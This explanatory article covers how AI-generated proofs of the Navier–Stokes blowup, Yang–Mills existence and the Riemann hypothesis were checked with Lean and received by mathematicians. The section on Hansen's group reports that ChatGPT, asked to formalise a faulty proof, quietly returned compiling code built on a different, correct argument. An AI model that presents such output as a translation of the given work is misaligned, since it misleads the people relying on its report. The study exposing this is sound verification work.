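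Whether the proof compiles is only one of the four things Buzzard wants checked. Another is whether the formal statement is the intended one. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to compare that statement with the Clay problem. On 9 September the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require a solution to appear in a recognised publication, stay in print for two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

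Hardly anyone could learn from the paper. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. According to Avigad, a person must be able to tell these things about a long proof to understand it. A reader could follow page 95 line by line and not know whether the theorem's main difficulty lay there or fifty pages earlier.

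Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, called it "a terribly written paper". Their own paper on the Euler equations with a smooth outside force also relied heavily on AI. He told NPR that OpenAI's decision to rush out an answer had forced him to publish that paper before he was satisfied with it, but that at least its introduction had all the key ideas.

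Specialists were nevertheless using OpenAI's result before the end of September. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) altered a smooth flow to be still in one spot, then placed a shrunken copy of the blowup flow there, so that the two flows would not interact. They showed that any smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, under a suitably weak measure of distance, to one that produces a blowup. Their method relies on the blowup flow's properties and does not require knowing how it was found.

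*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions* restates the theorem and also looks further inside the proof. It is about whether flows of this type can still blow up if the force is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals the sum of its Taylor series. An analytic force cannot be zero in one region and then switch on in another, as OpenAI's does. As the title indicates, the flows it studies stay regular. To compare them with OpenAI's construction, the researchers listed the construction's relevant properties and cited where each one appears in the manuscript. So some specialists could already find what they needed in the 166 pages, even while others justifiably called them unreadable.

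### Where the paper and the code part ways

On 6 October Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues questioned whether the Lean check was evidence about the paper itself. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called automatic formalisation. In one, an AI system receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and revises its code until Lean accepts some proof of the statement. In the other, it has to translate every definition, lemma and argument faithfully. Only the second could show that the written proof is correct. In the first, the system is rewarded for any valid proof, so it has an incentive to work around mistakes in the text.

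They demonstrated this with an elementary example. The inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 holds for x ≥ −1 because the left side equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned code that compiled but used the correct factorisation. Anyone who took the code as a check of the written proof would have accepted a faulty proof.

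Bastounis and colleagues compared estimates in the Navier–Stokes paper with the closest theorems they could find in a fixed version of OpenAI's code. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. They said in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, which may have made the model more likely to report one. But they quote both versions of each estimate and trace the differences through the code by hand, so their findings do not depend on the model's output.

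One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, about functions of two variables that repeat periodically in both directions. The task is to solve Nφ = F, where

N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

and to bound the solution φ, written N⁻¹F. One breaks F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant factor, solving the equation divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be very small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times larger. The solution is well behaved only if the waves in F fade quickly enough as k grows, and the more derivatives of F one can bound, the faster they must fade.

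In the paper, bounding the solution and its derivatives up to order m takes four more derivatives of F:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The corresponding Lean theorem takes five more, and several related theorems in the code have the same requirement. The paper's argument reduces to summing 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all pairs k of whole numbers, while the code sums a similar expression with a fourth power. Both sums are finite, since any power above 2 suffices in two dimensions.

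This discrepancy looks harmless. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and a proof can usually use one more. The paper's short argument for its stronger bound also seems correct. But Lean has checked only a weaker bound, so the evidence for the paper's version is that a person can follow that argument.

The other, more fundamental mismatch is in the proof of uniqueness, which supposes that there are two solutions and tries to show that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero. One step bounds the effect of the difference in pressure at a distance of about R. The paper's bound depends on the size of w there, while the code's also depends on how steeply w varies. Bastounis and colleagues found no simple way to derive the paper's bound from the code's.

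The two versions of this step also have different proofs. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The code needs only a simpler case, which follows easily from breaking functions into waves. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen this route to avoid formalising the published theorem, much as Commelin had found a way round a difficult result in Scholze's proof. The code's version is stronger than the paper's in one respect, since it holds at every moment and not just at almost every moment.

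Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other proof and that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". Hansen himself thinks that the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the proof that mathematicians are trying to read is partly different from the one that Lean has checked.

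OpenAI had described the code as formalising the "results presented in" its papers. That is arguably accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but many readers would expect the code to cover the lemmas too. A mathematician who uses only the main theorem can rely on the Lean check, but one who borrows a bound from page 95 has to check it by hand or find the matching Lean theorem. The study of analytic forces is fairly safe because it assumes the properties it needs. If OpenAI's paper had misdescribed one of those properties, the study's theorem would still hold, but it might not apply to OpenAI's flow.

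Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in general. Working out what an ambiguous sentence means can require settling an arbitrarily hard mathematical question, and they argue that the general task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts but implies much less about any particular paper, just as programmers can still prove that a particular program stops. Careful people can compare 166 pages with their formal version, though Bastounis and colleagues found the work delicate and very slow even for two estimates. They did not measure how much of the rest agrees, so their abstract's conclusion that the two proofs do not correspond is best read as a finding about individual steps, which does not mean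 the proofs have nothing in common.

### The idea inside the 166 pages

On 26 October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong said that several groups of experts had largely understood the ideas in the paper. The central idea is that an instability in the flow generates the oscillations the proof needs.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have written an account of the proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), which they released in September, constructs a flow that keeps approximately the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up. This flow almost satisfies the equations, but leaves an error that becomes infinite at the moment of blowup. The error has the form of a stress, an internal push or pull between neighbouring parts of the fluid. Unless this error is removed, the outside force would have to be infinite to balance it.

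The second half, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), appeared in November and cancels the stress with short bursts of rapid oscillation. This is possible because the momentum that a fluid carries along depends on the square of its velocity. Suppose that the velocity along a line is U + a cos(kx), where k is large. The ripple averages to zero, so the average velocity is still U, but the average of the squared velocity is U² + a²/2, because the average of cos² is 1/2. Even a very fine ripple can therefore transport a definite amount of momentum without changing the average velocity. Lei and Ren choose the oscillations so that this transport cancels the stress. They then make further corrections until the remaining error is a smooth force, and the speed still becomes infinite.

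Mathematicians already had a technique, called convex integration, for cancelling a stress with fine ripples. They design the ripples themselves and add them in stages. Each set of ripples cancels most of the current error but creates a smaller one, which the next stage cancels with still finer ripples. After infinitely many stages the error is gone, but the accumulated ripples usually make the resulting flow rough. Convex integration therefore produces generalised solutions, in Leray's sense or a weaker one, but the Clay problem requires the flow to be smooth right up to the blowup.

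An instability avoids much of this trouble because the flow itself makes the ripples grow, just as small waves on water can draw energy from the wind. Ripples that arise this way already follow the fluid's equations closely, so later corrections and the outside force have much less to absorb. The mathematician still has to start the right disturbance at the right place and time.

The decisive steps are finding a shrinking vortex with an error of a suitable form and showing that the vortex's instability produces ripples that can cancel the error. The Fourier estimate in Lemma 8.6 is a routine tool. A person who knows this can answer much of Gómez-Serrano's complaint.

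In October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) proposed a blowup in a model of fluid moving through a porous material such as sand. It takes its method directly from the unforced Euler manuscript. That proof starts with an exact smooth solution and repeatedly adds localised oscillations and corrections, each time getting a new exact solution. The changes to the starting motion shrink so fast that their sum is smooth, while the steepness of the later flow grows without limit. Adapting this method to another equation meets one of Avigad's tests, provided that people made the adaptation and did not leave it entirely to their AI tools.

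### Proof digestion

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into something other mathematicians can understand and use. When people found all the proofs, they did much of this work while trying to solve the problem, so nobody had to treat it as a separate job.

Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, explains this by distinguishing a mathematical project's explicit goal, settling the conjecture, from implicit goals such as recording where people got stuck, citing earlier work and learning from failures. Mathematicians never needed to list the implicit goals because they met them while working on the solution. Tao warns that AI tools can now achieve the explicit goal without the implicit ones. For example, a system may produce a proof that passes Lean's check but does not credit the papers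 its ideas came from.

OpenAI's paper reached its explicit goal in 88 hours, and specialists then spent weeks recovering some of what a human author would have known from the start. Lei and Ren's two papers are unusual in being purely expository. They "claim no original mathematical contribution", and their stated aim is to make OpenAI's proof readable and accessible.

Digestion can also help with verification. If other experts read Lei and Ren's version and find no mistake, they will have checked a written argument in the traditional way, a check that the Lean code did not provide. Mathematicians could instead digest the proof in the code, where they would know from the beginning that every step is valid. That proof also doesn't need a published theorem that the paper cites. So far they have mostly worked from the paper, probably because even badly written prose is easier to learn from than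 Lean code that wasn't written for people to read.

How much work it takes to understand a proof depends partly on what its producers release with it. Buzzard said at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to the Hindustan Times. A table linking each lemma in the paper to its Lean counterpart would have spared Hansen's group much of their searching and shown readers which steps the code confirmed. Commelin's blueprint had such links, but OpenAI would have had to add them to an existing proof and check that they were right.

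### A blowup with no outside force

The OpenAI theorem does not settle whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without an external force. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. The fluid must already be moving, since a fluid at rest would stay at rest, but its initial motion is smooth. This result is stronger than a blowup with a force, because statements C and D allow any smooth force, including zero, while A and B concern only fluids without one. An unforced blowup in the setting of A would therefore prove C and disprove A.

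Alpöge and Buckmaster cannot use an outside force to absorb leftover errors, so their flow must satisfy the equations exactly. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate. Such a certificate typically contains an approximate solution and precise bounds on its error, from which one can prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

Approximate numbers can support an exact theorem. For example, let g(x) = x³ − x − 1. Then g(1.32) = −0.020032 and g(1.33) = 0.022637. Since g is continuous and changes sign, it must be exactly zero somewhere between 1.32 and 1.33, even though nobody has written down all the digits of that number. For a fluid, the approximation can involve a very large number of coefficients, and a program has to carry a guaranteed error bound through every calculation. A reader without the data cannot repeat those calculations, even if the accompanying paper is clear.

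In late November, the Hindustan Times (2026) reported that, according to the paper's code repository, the certificate had not yet been released. No one outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem. A Lean proof that takes the certificate's conclusions as given establishes only a conditional theorem for anyone without the data. Until Alpöge and Buckmaster release their certificate, or instructions for regenerating it like those Heule and colleagues published, other mathematicians can study the argument but cannot finish checking it. For now, they can rely only on the Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force.

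## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and its unpublished Yang–Mills proof

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 more mathematics papers at once. Anyone could read them, but there were far more than mathematicians could check. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem, but left five physicists to decide when anyone else could read it. Many people wanted to check this proof but at first had nothing to read. The physicists released the last of the material on 25 November.

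### Code that stops short of the theorem

The October papers solve or make progress on 372 major problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Buzzard wrote on Xena that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also wrote that 290 theorems came with code. That number may be lower because some theorems take up more than one paper.

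"Some Lean code" can mean much less than a formal proof of the main theorem. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. It seems to him that the company did not wait for all the formalisations to be finished and included whatever code it had.

His example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Multiplicity measures how far a curve or other shape is from being smooth at a point, and it is 1 at a smooth point. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp cusp at the origin. A typical line y = mx through the origin meets the curve where x²(m² − x) = 0. The factor x² means that the line meets the cusp twice, so the multiplicity there is 2. Lech's conjecture is, roughly, that extending the ring of functions near a point in a well-behaved way cannot lower the multiplicity.

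The paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in every dimension and over every kind of number system. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right. Even if Lean accepted all the code, anyone who wanted to use the conjecture would still have to check the paper by hand.

A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Such errors are easy to overlook. For example, a² − 2ab − b² looks like a plausible expansion of (a − b)² and is correct when b = 0, but Lean would reject it. However, the test by Hansen's group showed that a formal proof of the main theorem does not always expose such an error in the text.

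Three of the roughly 400 papers without code have been retracted, which is less than 1%. The true error rate could be much higher, because people can only find errors in papers they have read closely. Buzzard stressed in November that for many of the papers with code, nobody had yet gone through his four questions, though he had no reason to expect that any would fail.

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that publishing over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). In September, 25 leading mathematicians had already complained in an open letter that AI companies often rushed to announce solutions. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their view that this leaves no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. Both omissions make a paper harder to check, because a referee normally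 concentrates on what is new and compares the rest with known results. If the paper does not separate the two, the referee has to go through everything.

### How fast to formalise mathematics

An obvious remedy is to formalise more, and AI systems can now do this quickly. Some enthusiasts want to use them to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible, as a legacy for future generations. Seven experts on formal proof responded on 16 October in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They share the aim but think a rushed effort would do lasting damage.

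The retracted papers show why speed is appealing. If OpenAI had first insisted on a formal proof of each main theorem, either the sign error would have stopped the proof from compiling or Lean would have accepted a proof that avoided it. The code would not have needed to be elegant. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean check was valuable for a new result like the Navier–Stokes theorem.

However, most established theorems are not in serious doubt, so another guarantee that they are true adds little. Avigad and colleagues argue that a formal version of such a theorem is valuable only if people use it, for example to look for generalisations or connections between fields. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on how densely equal spheres can fill higher-dimensional space. A group of mathematicians was already formalising these results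 and found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth. They threw it away and continued with their own version of the eight-dimensional case, still with plenty of help from AI. Similarly, Buzzard is still formalising a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though Claude has already produced a version that compiles.

Code that compiles can be hard to reuse because of its definitions. One program might define a polynomial as a list of coefficients and another as a function that gives the coefficient of each power. Both definitions are correct, but a theorem that uses one does not apply to the other until somebody proves them equivalent. A library that many agents write quickly could contain thousands of such mismatches.

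Avigad and colleagues say that a poor formalisation of existing results is worse than none. That seems too strong for a single theorem, since the sphere-packing group discarded the code they did not want. The claim is more plausible for a whole library. Once thousands of files depend on an awkward definition, changing it means repairing them all, and few institutions will pay people to redo work that is officially finished. AI systems may make the repairs easy, which would weaken the argument, but people would still have to decide which definitions they wanted.

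Their own proposal relies heavily on AI. They expect AI systems to write formal proofs while working and use Lean to discard wrong reasoning, which requires a good library far larger than today's. They also praise two results from AI companies that other mathematicians have built on: OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function. Some of their close colleagues oppose any large-scale use of AI for formalisation.

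A rough formal proof is worth having quickly for new results that nobody has time to referee, and it never has to go into a library that others build on. Those who want speed are right about most of the October papers. Their argument is much weaker for textbook mathematics, where correctness is rarely the problem.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment, but mathematicians had not proved that a full quantum version exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The prize problem is to prove that this version exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

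OpenAI claims to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks, exists, but it has proved nothing about the mass gap. In its announcement, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the company also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them, and of a "unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of all known particles. The announcement also reported a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain computations must take.

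The usual way to construct Yang–Mills theory starts with a finite grid of points in place of continuous space and time. Each link between neighbouring points carries a matrix, and every arrangement U of matrices has a probability proportional to e^(−S(U)), where S(U) is called the action. On a finite grid, all averages over these arrangements are well defined. The hard part is showing that they approach sensible limits as the grid gets finer and then as it grows to fill all of space and time. Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed powerful techniques for the first of these limits in the 1980s, and OpenAI's proof builds on them. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told The Economist he thought ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

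A proof can show that a limit exists without revealing much about it. For example, the numbers sin 1, sin 2, sin 3 and so on all lie between −1 and 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that one can pick out an endless sequence of them that approaches a limit, but different choices lead to different limits. Applied to finer and finer grids, this kind of reasoning, called a compactness argument, might produce a quantum theory that nobody can identify. It could even be a free theory, in which particles never interact. A commenter on Woit's post pointed out that a mass gap would not show that the theory is Yang–Mills, since other theories can have one, and said he knew of no standard list of tests that would.

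The official description of the prize problem, by Witten and Arthur Jaffe, therefore excludes proofs of existence by compactness alone unless other methods establish properties of the limit. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, written after the Lean code came out, argues that OpenAI has produced exactly this excluded kind of proof and that its claim to have solved part of the problem is misleading. The five physicists examining the proof, including Jaffe, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to identify the theory as Yang–Mills theory, so they devised stronger tests, which it passed.

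The physicists and Woit are partly answering different questions. A construction can pass good tests for being Yang–Mills theory and still lack some of the properties that the prize requires. Witten called the proof a very important milestone but thought a proof of the mass gap was probably far off. So it is safer to say that OpenAI has a formal proof of an existence theorem for pure Yang–Mills theory than that it has solved half of the prize problem.

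### Thirty days of waiting

OpenAI dated its written proof for pure Yang–Mills theory to 9 September and its proof for QCD to 18 September. It said it had delayed the announcement until Lean had checked the long, complex argument, and that the formalisation of pure Yang–Mills theory was complete on 16 October. For the result on the exponential time hypothesis, it asked a group of outside experts to write an explanation and published the AI-written proof straight away. The physicists chose instead to prepare their own account before releasing anything, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. David Gross chaired their group, and the other members were Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

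Mathematicians objected at once. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, formed to advise OpenAI on releasing results, called for immediate publication. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it argued that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. It added that the formalisation OpenAI had said it was waiting for was now finished, so there was "no scientific reason" to wait. At the Royal Society meeting on 29 October, others complained that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, the Hindustan Times reports.

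On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of code, but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. Within hours, according to Woit, other groups were using AI agents to produce similar explanatory documents from the code and publishing them.

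The physicists released everything else on 25 November, including the written proof and the material on QCD. In an accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. OpenAI had brought them an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought it their duty to check it before passing it on. They had found that the formal theorem was weak and that earlier work was not properly credited. They thought such problems justified holding material for a short, fixed period, so that readers would receive it with an account of what it establishes. They compared this to the few days that moderators hold new papers on the preprint server arXiv. But they conceded that a group should not set the policy it applies, and promised not to delay any more releases before physicists had discussed the question openly.

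The comparison with arXiv is seriously flawed because, as a commenter on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* pointed out, moderators do not publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. OpenAI had already announced its result, so withholding the proof did not stop a misleading claim from spreading and only kept people from challenging it. The physicists' discovery does show that somebody needed to compare the formal theorem with the announcement, but outsiders could have done that too, and a larger group might have found the weakness sooner.

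### What an outsider could reasonably believe

Until 10 November, people outside the group could judge the Yang–Mills claim only by OpenAI's word and its record. These gave the claim some support, since Lean had confirmed the company's Navier–Stokes theorem and OpenAI said that Lean had confirmed this one too. The five physicists' involvement added less than it seemed to, because they had not yet vouched for the result. They said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

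The claim about QCD had even less support. Nobody could read the proof, and OpenAI had given a completion date only for the formalisation of pure Yang–Mills theory. An outsider could reasonably think that the company had something substantial, but had no good grounds to treat the theorem as established or use it in other work.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates what the secrecy cost. Suppose that 10% of long machine-written proofs without Lean code contain a fatal error, and that a careful reader of a faulty proof finds the error 80% of the time. If such a reader studies a proof and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it contains a fatal error falls to

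(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. For a proof that no one outside the company has read, it stays at 10%, however many weeks go by without bad news.

Publishing a proof does not lower the risk either until somebody reads it. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory, and they said they too had an existence proof in four dimensions. It ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages, and Woit considered it useless in that form. Anyone could look for mistakes in it, but few people had time to read that much.

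Outsiders also had to guess what OpenAI's claims meant. Woit at first suspected that "existence" might refer only to a small, finite region of space. Once the code was public, he could replace that guess with his specific objection about compactness. In the released material, the "unified completion of the Standard Model" is a theory based on a symmetry called SU(5). Woit points out that it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. Someone who took OpenAI's phrase literally would therefore have misunderstood what OpenAI had proved, even if every step of the proof is valid.

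OpenAI could have avoided much of this by publishing the formal statements and their definitions on the day of the announcement, even without the proofs. Specialists could then have begun checking the wording at once, which is where the physicists found the weakness. The texts on QCD and the SU(5) theory have been public since 25 November, but the physicists marked them as unassessed, and Woit describes the accompanying notes as highly incomplete. For now, anyone who wants to rely on either result has to check it first, as with the October papers that have no Lean code.

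## Checking the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 anyone could download Alpöge's whole formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the statement it had to match was already in Mathlib. People could therefore start checking the proof at once, whereas outsiders had to wait two weeks after OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof to read even the formal statement. But Alpöge published no paper, so people had nothing they could study to understand his proof.

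### The hypothesis and its generalised form

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler found that the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n is also a product, with one factor 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) for each prime p. Each factor is itself a series. For p = 2 it is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …. Multiplying the series for all the primes gives each term 1/nˢ exactly once, because every positive whole number is a product of primes in only one way.

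The sum also works for complex numbers s with a real part above 1. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1 and showed that its zeros, the points where it equals 0, control how the primes are distributed. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and all its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. In 1859, Riemann called this very likely but did not pursue a proof because he did not need one for his eight-page memoir, according to an Anthropic paper that lists Claude as its author.

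The hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262, as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to x is always less than

√x · log x / 8π

once x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this comes to about 1.1 million. Without the hypothesis, the best bounds that mathematicians can prove for large x grow almost as fast as x itself.

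Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet introduced similar functions to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. One of them is

L(χ, s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The signs come from a Dirichlet character χ modulo 4, which is 1 for numbers with remainder 1 on division by 4, −1 for those with remainder 3, and 0 for even numbers. In general, a character modulo N assigns to each whole number n a complex number χ(n) that depends only on the remainder of n on division by N. The value is 0 exactly when n and N share a factor greater than 1, and χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n) for all m and n. The L-function of χ is the sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, extended to other complex numbers s as Riemann extended ζ.

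The generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions states that, for every N and every χ, all zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1 have real part 1/2. The original hypothesis is the case N = 1. The general version limits, for example, how unevenly the odd primes can split between remainders 1 and 3 when divided by 4. Below 100, 11 primes leave remainder 1 and 13 leave remainder 3.

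Alpöge's proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, though mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much wider families of functions. Alpöge expects a further version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, to follow "with more time".

### Fourteen archives and a four-page note

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website and 14 archive files of Lean code. The archives contain 175,187 files and 17 million lines, about eight times as many lines as Mathlib. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. The code ends in five theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for the generalised version.

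The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Its timeline, which Alpöge says Claude compiled, runs from 6 October to 16 November and ends with the entry "GRH". He and Claude had tried to write the argument out in prose, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge decided that posting such a "travesty of 'slop'" would be inappropriate and released only the Lean code.

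Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Off the Kuff's blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes him from a newspaper report. His complaint is about what authors owe their readers and has no bearing on Buzzard's four questions about a formal proof, which people can answer without following the argument.

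### Is the formal statement right?

Mathlib defines the hypothesis in three lines:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s that is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The trivial zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on, written as −2(n + 1) because n can be 0. The statement excludes s = 1 because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. As Loeffler and Stoll explain, ζ(1) has no sensible value, so Mathlib has to assign one, and the exclusion stops that value from affecting the hypothesis.

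Confirming that `riemannZeta` is Riemann's function is harder. Loeffler and Stoll built it from a theory of theta functions, another kind of infinite series, and needed about 3,300 lines to extend the L-functions beyond the region where their sums converge. But readers don't have to follow this construction. Only one function is differentiable at every complex number except 1 and equals the sum of 1/nˢ wherever the real part of s is above 1, and Mathlib includes proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll also proved Euler's product formula and his result that ζ(2) = π²/6. A serious mistake in the definition would almost certainly have made one of these proofs fail.

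A consequence of Alpöge's theorem gives another test, and its statement does not mention the zeta function at all. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the inequality

σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n > 5,040

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For n = 5,040 the inequality just fails, because the left side is 19,344 and the right side about 19,237. For n = 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 on the left and about 39,900 on the right. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to get a formal proof of Robin's inequality, which passed a full run of the comparison program `comparator`, Maier reports. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been too weak, the step from it to Robin's inequality should have failed.

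On the day of the announcement, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) described the proof as not independently verified, and Freedom Bunker added that number theorists still had to confirm that the final theorem was Riemann's hypothesis. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in their certificate of 21 November that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the theorem's statement and that Alpöge's code proves it.

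### Compiling 175,187 files

Alpöge's library is about 30% longer than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard wrote on Xena that the Fermat proof had exhausted his machine's memory. Even so, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's library without errors by the time of the certificate, and all of them obtained the same exported proof. Compiling it took hours, and *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) mentions a livestream on which people could watch the progress percentage.

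Two mathematicians kept public records of the checks. One of them, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, successfully compiled all 175,187 files on his university's servers and gives his results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026). He used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs, so Claude was helping to check a proof it had helped to write. The verdict came from Lean and did not depend on Claude's judgement, which would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein also published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat every step.

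The other record is by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. According to Maier's summary of the checks, the copy of Mathlib in Alpöge's archive matches the official one byte for byte, which rules out a quietly changed definition there. A text search of the code found no `sorry`, no new axioms and no commands that bypass the kernel. Volunteers also compiled everything a second time in a sandbox without network access and got exactly the same exported proof. One file compiles slightly differently each time, but this does not change the proof.

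### Comparing the theorems and replaying the proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement using `comparator` and a comparison mode of `con-leche`, a new checker. Both programs found an exact match. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that all five theorems matched.

A persistent critic claimed on 23 November to have deciphered the code and found that it does not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Singal reports that the claim spread widely among people sceptical of AI but that, according to experts, everything has held up. To establish the claim, a critic would have to find a mistake in Mathlib's three-line definition, in the comparison or in the checkers, and puzzling code elsewhere in the library is not evidence of such a mistake.

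To check whether the proof is valid, Rubinstein first confirmed that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, on the 1,484,729 declarations (such as definitions and lemmas) that the theorems depend on, and it reported no errors. Another independent checker, lean4lean, accepted the proof, as did `con-leche` and a related checker, `con-ron`. Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary checks and leave all the checking to the kernel. This is legitimate, but it makes the kernel and the independent checkers more important.

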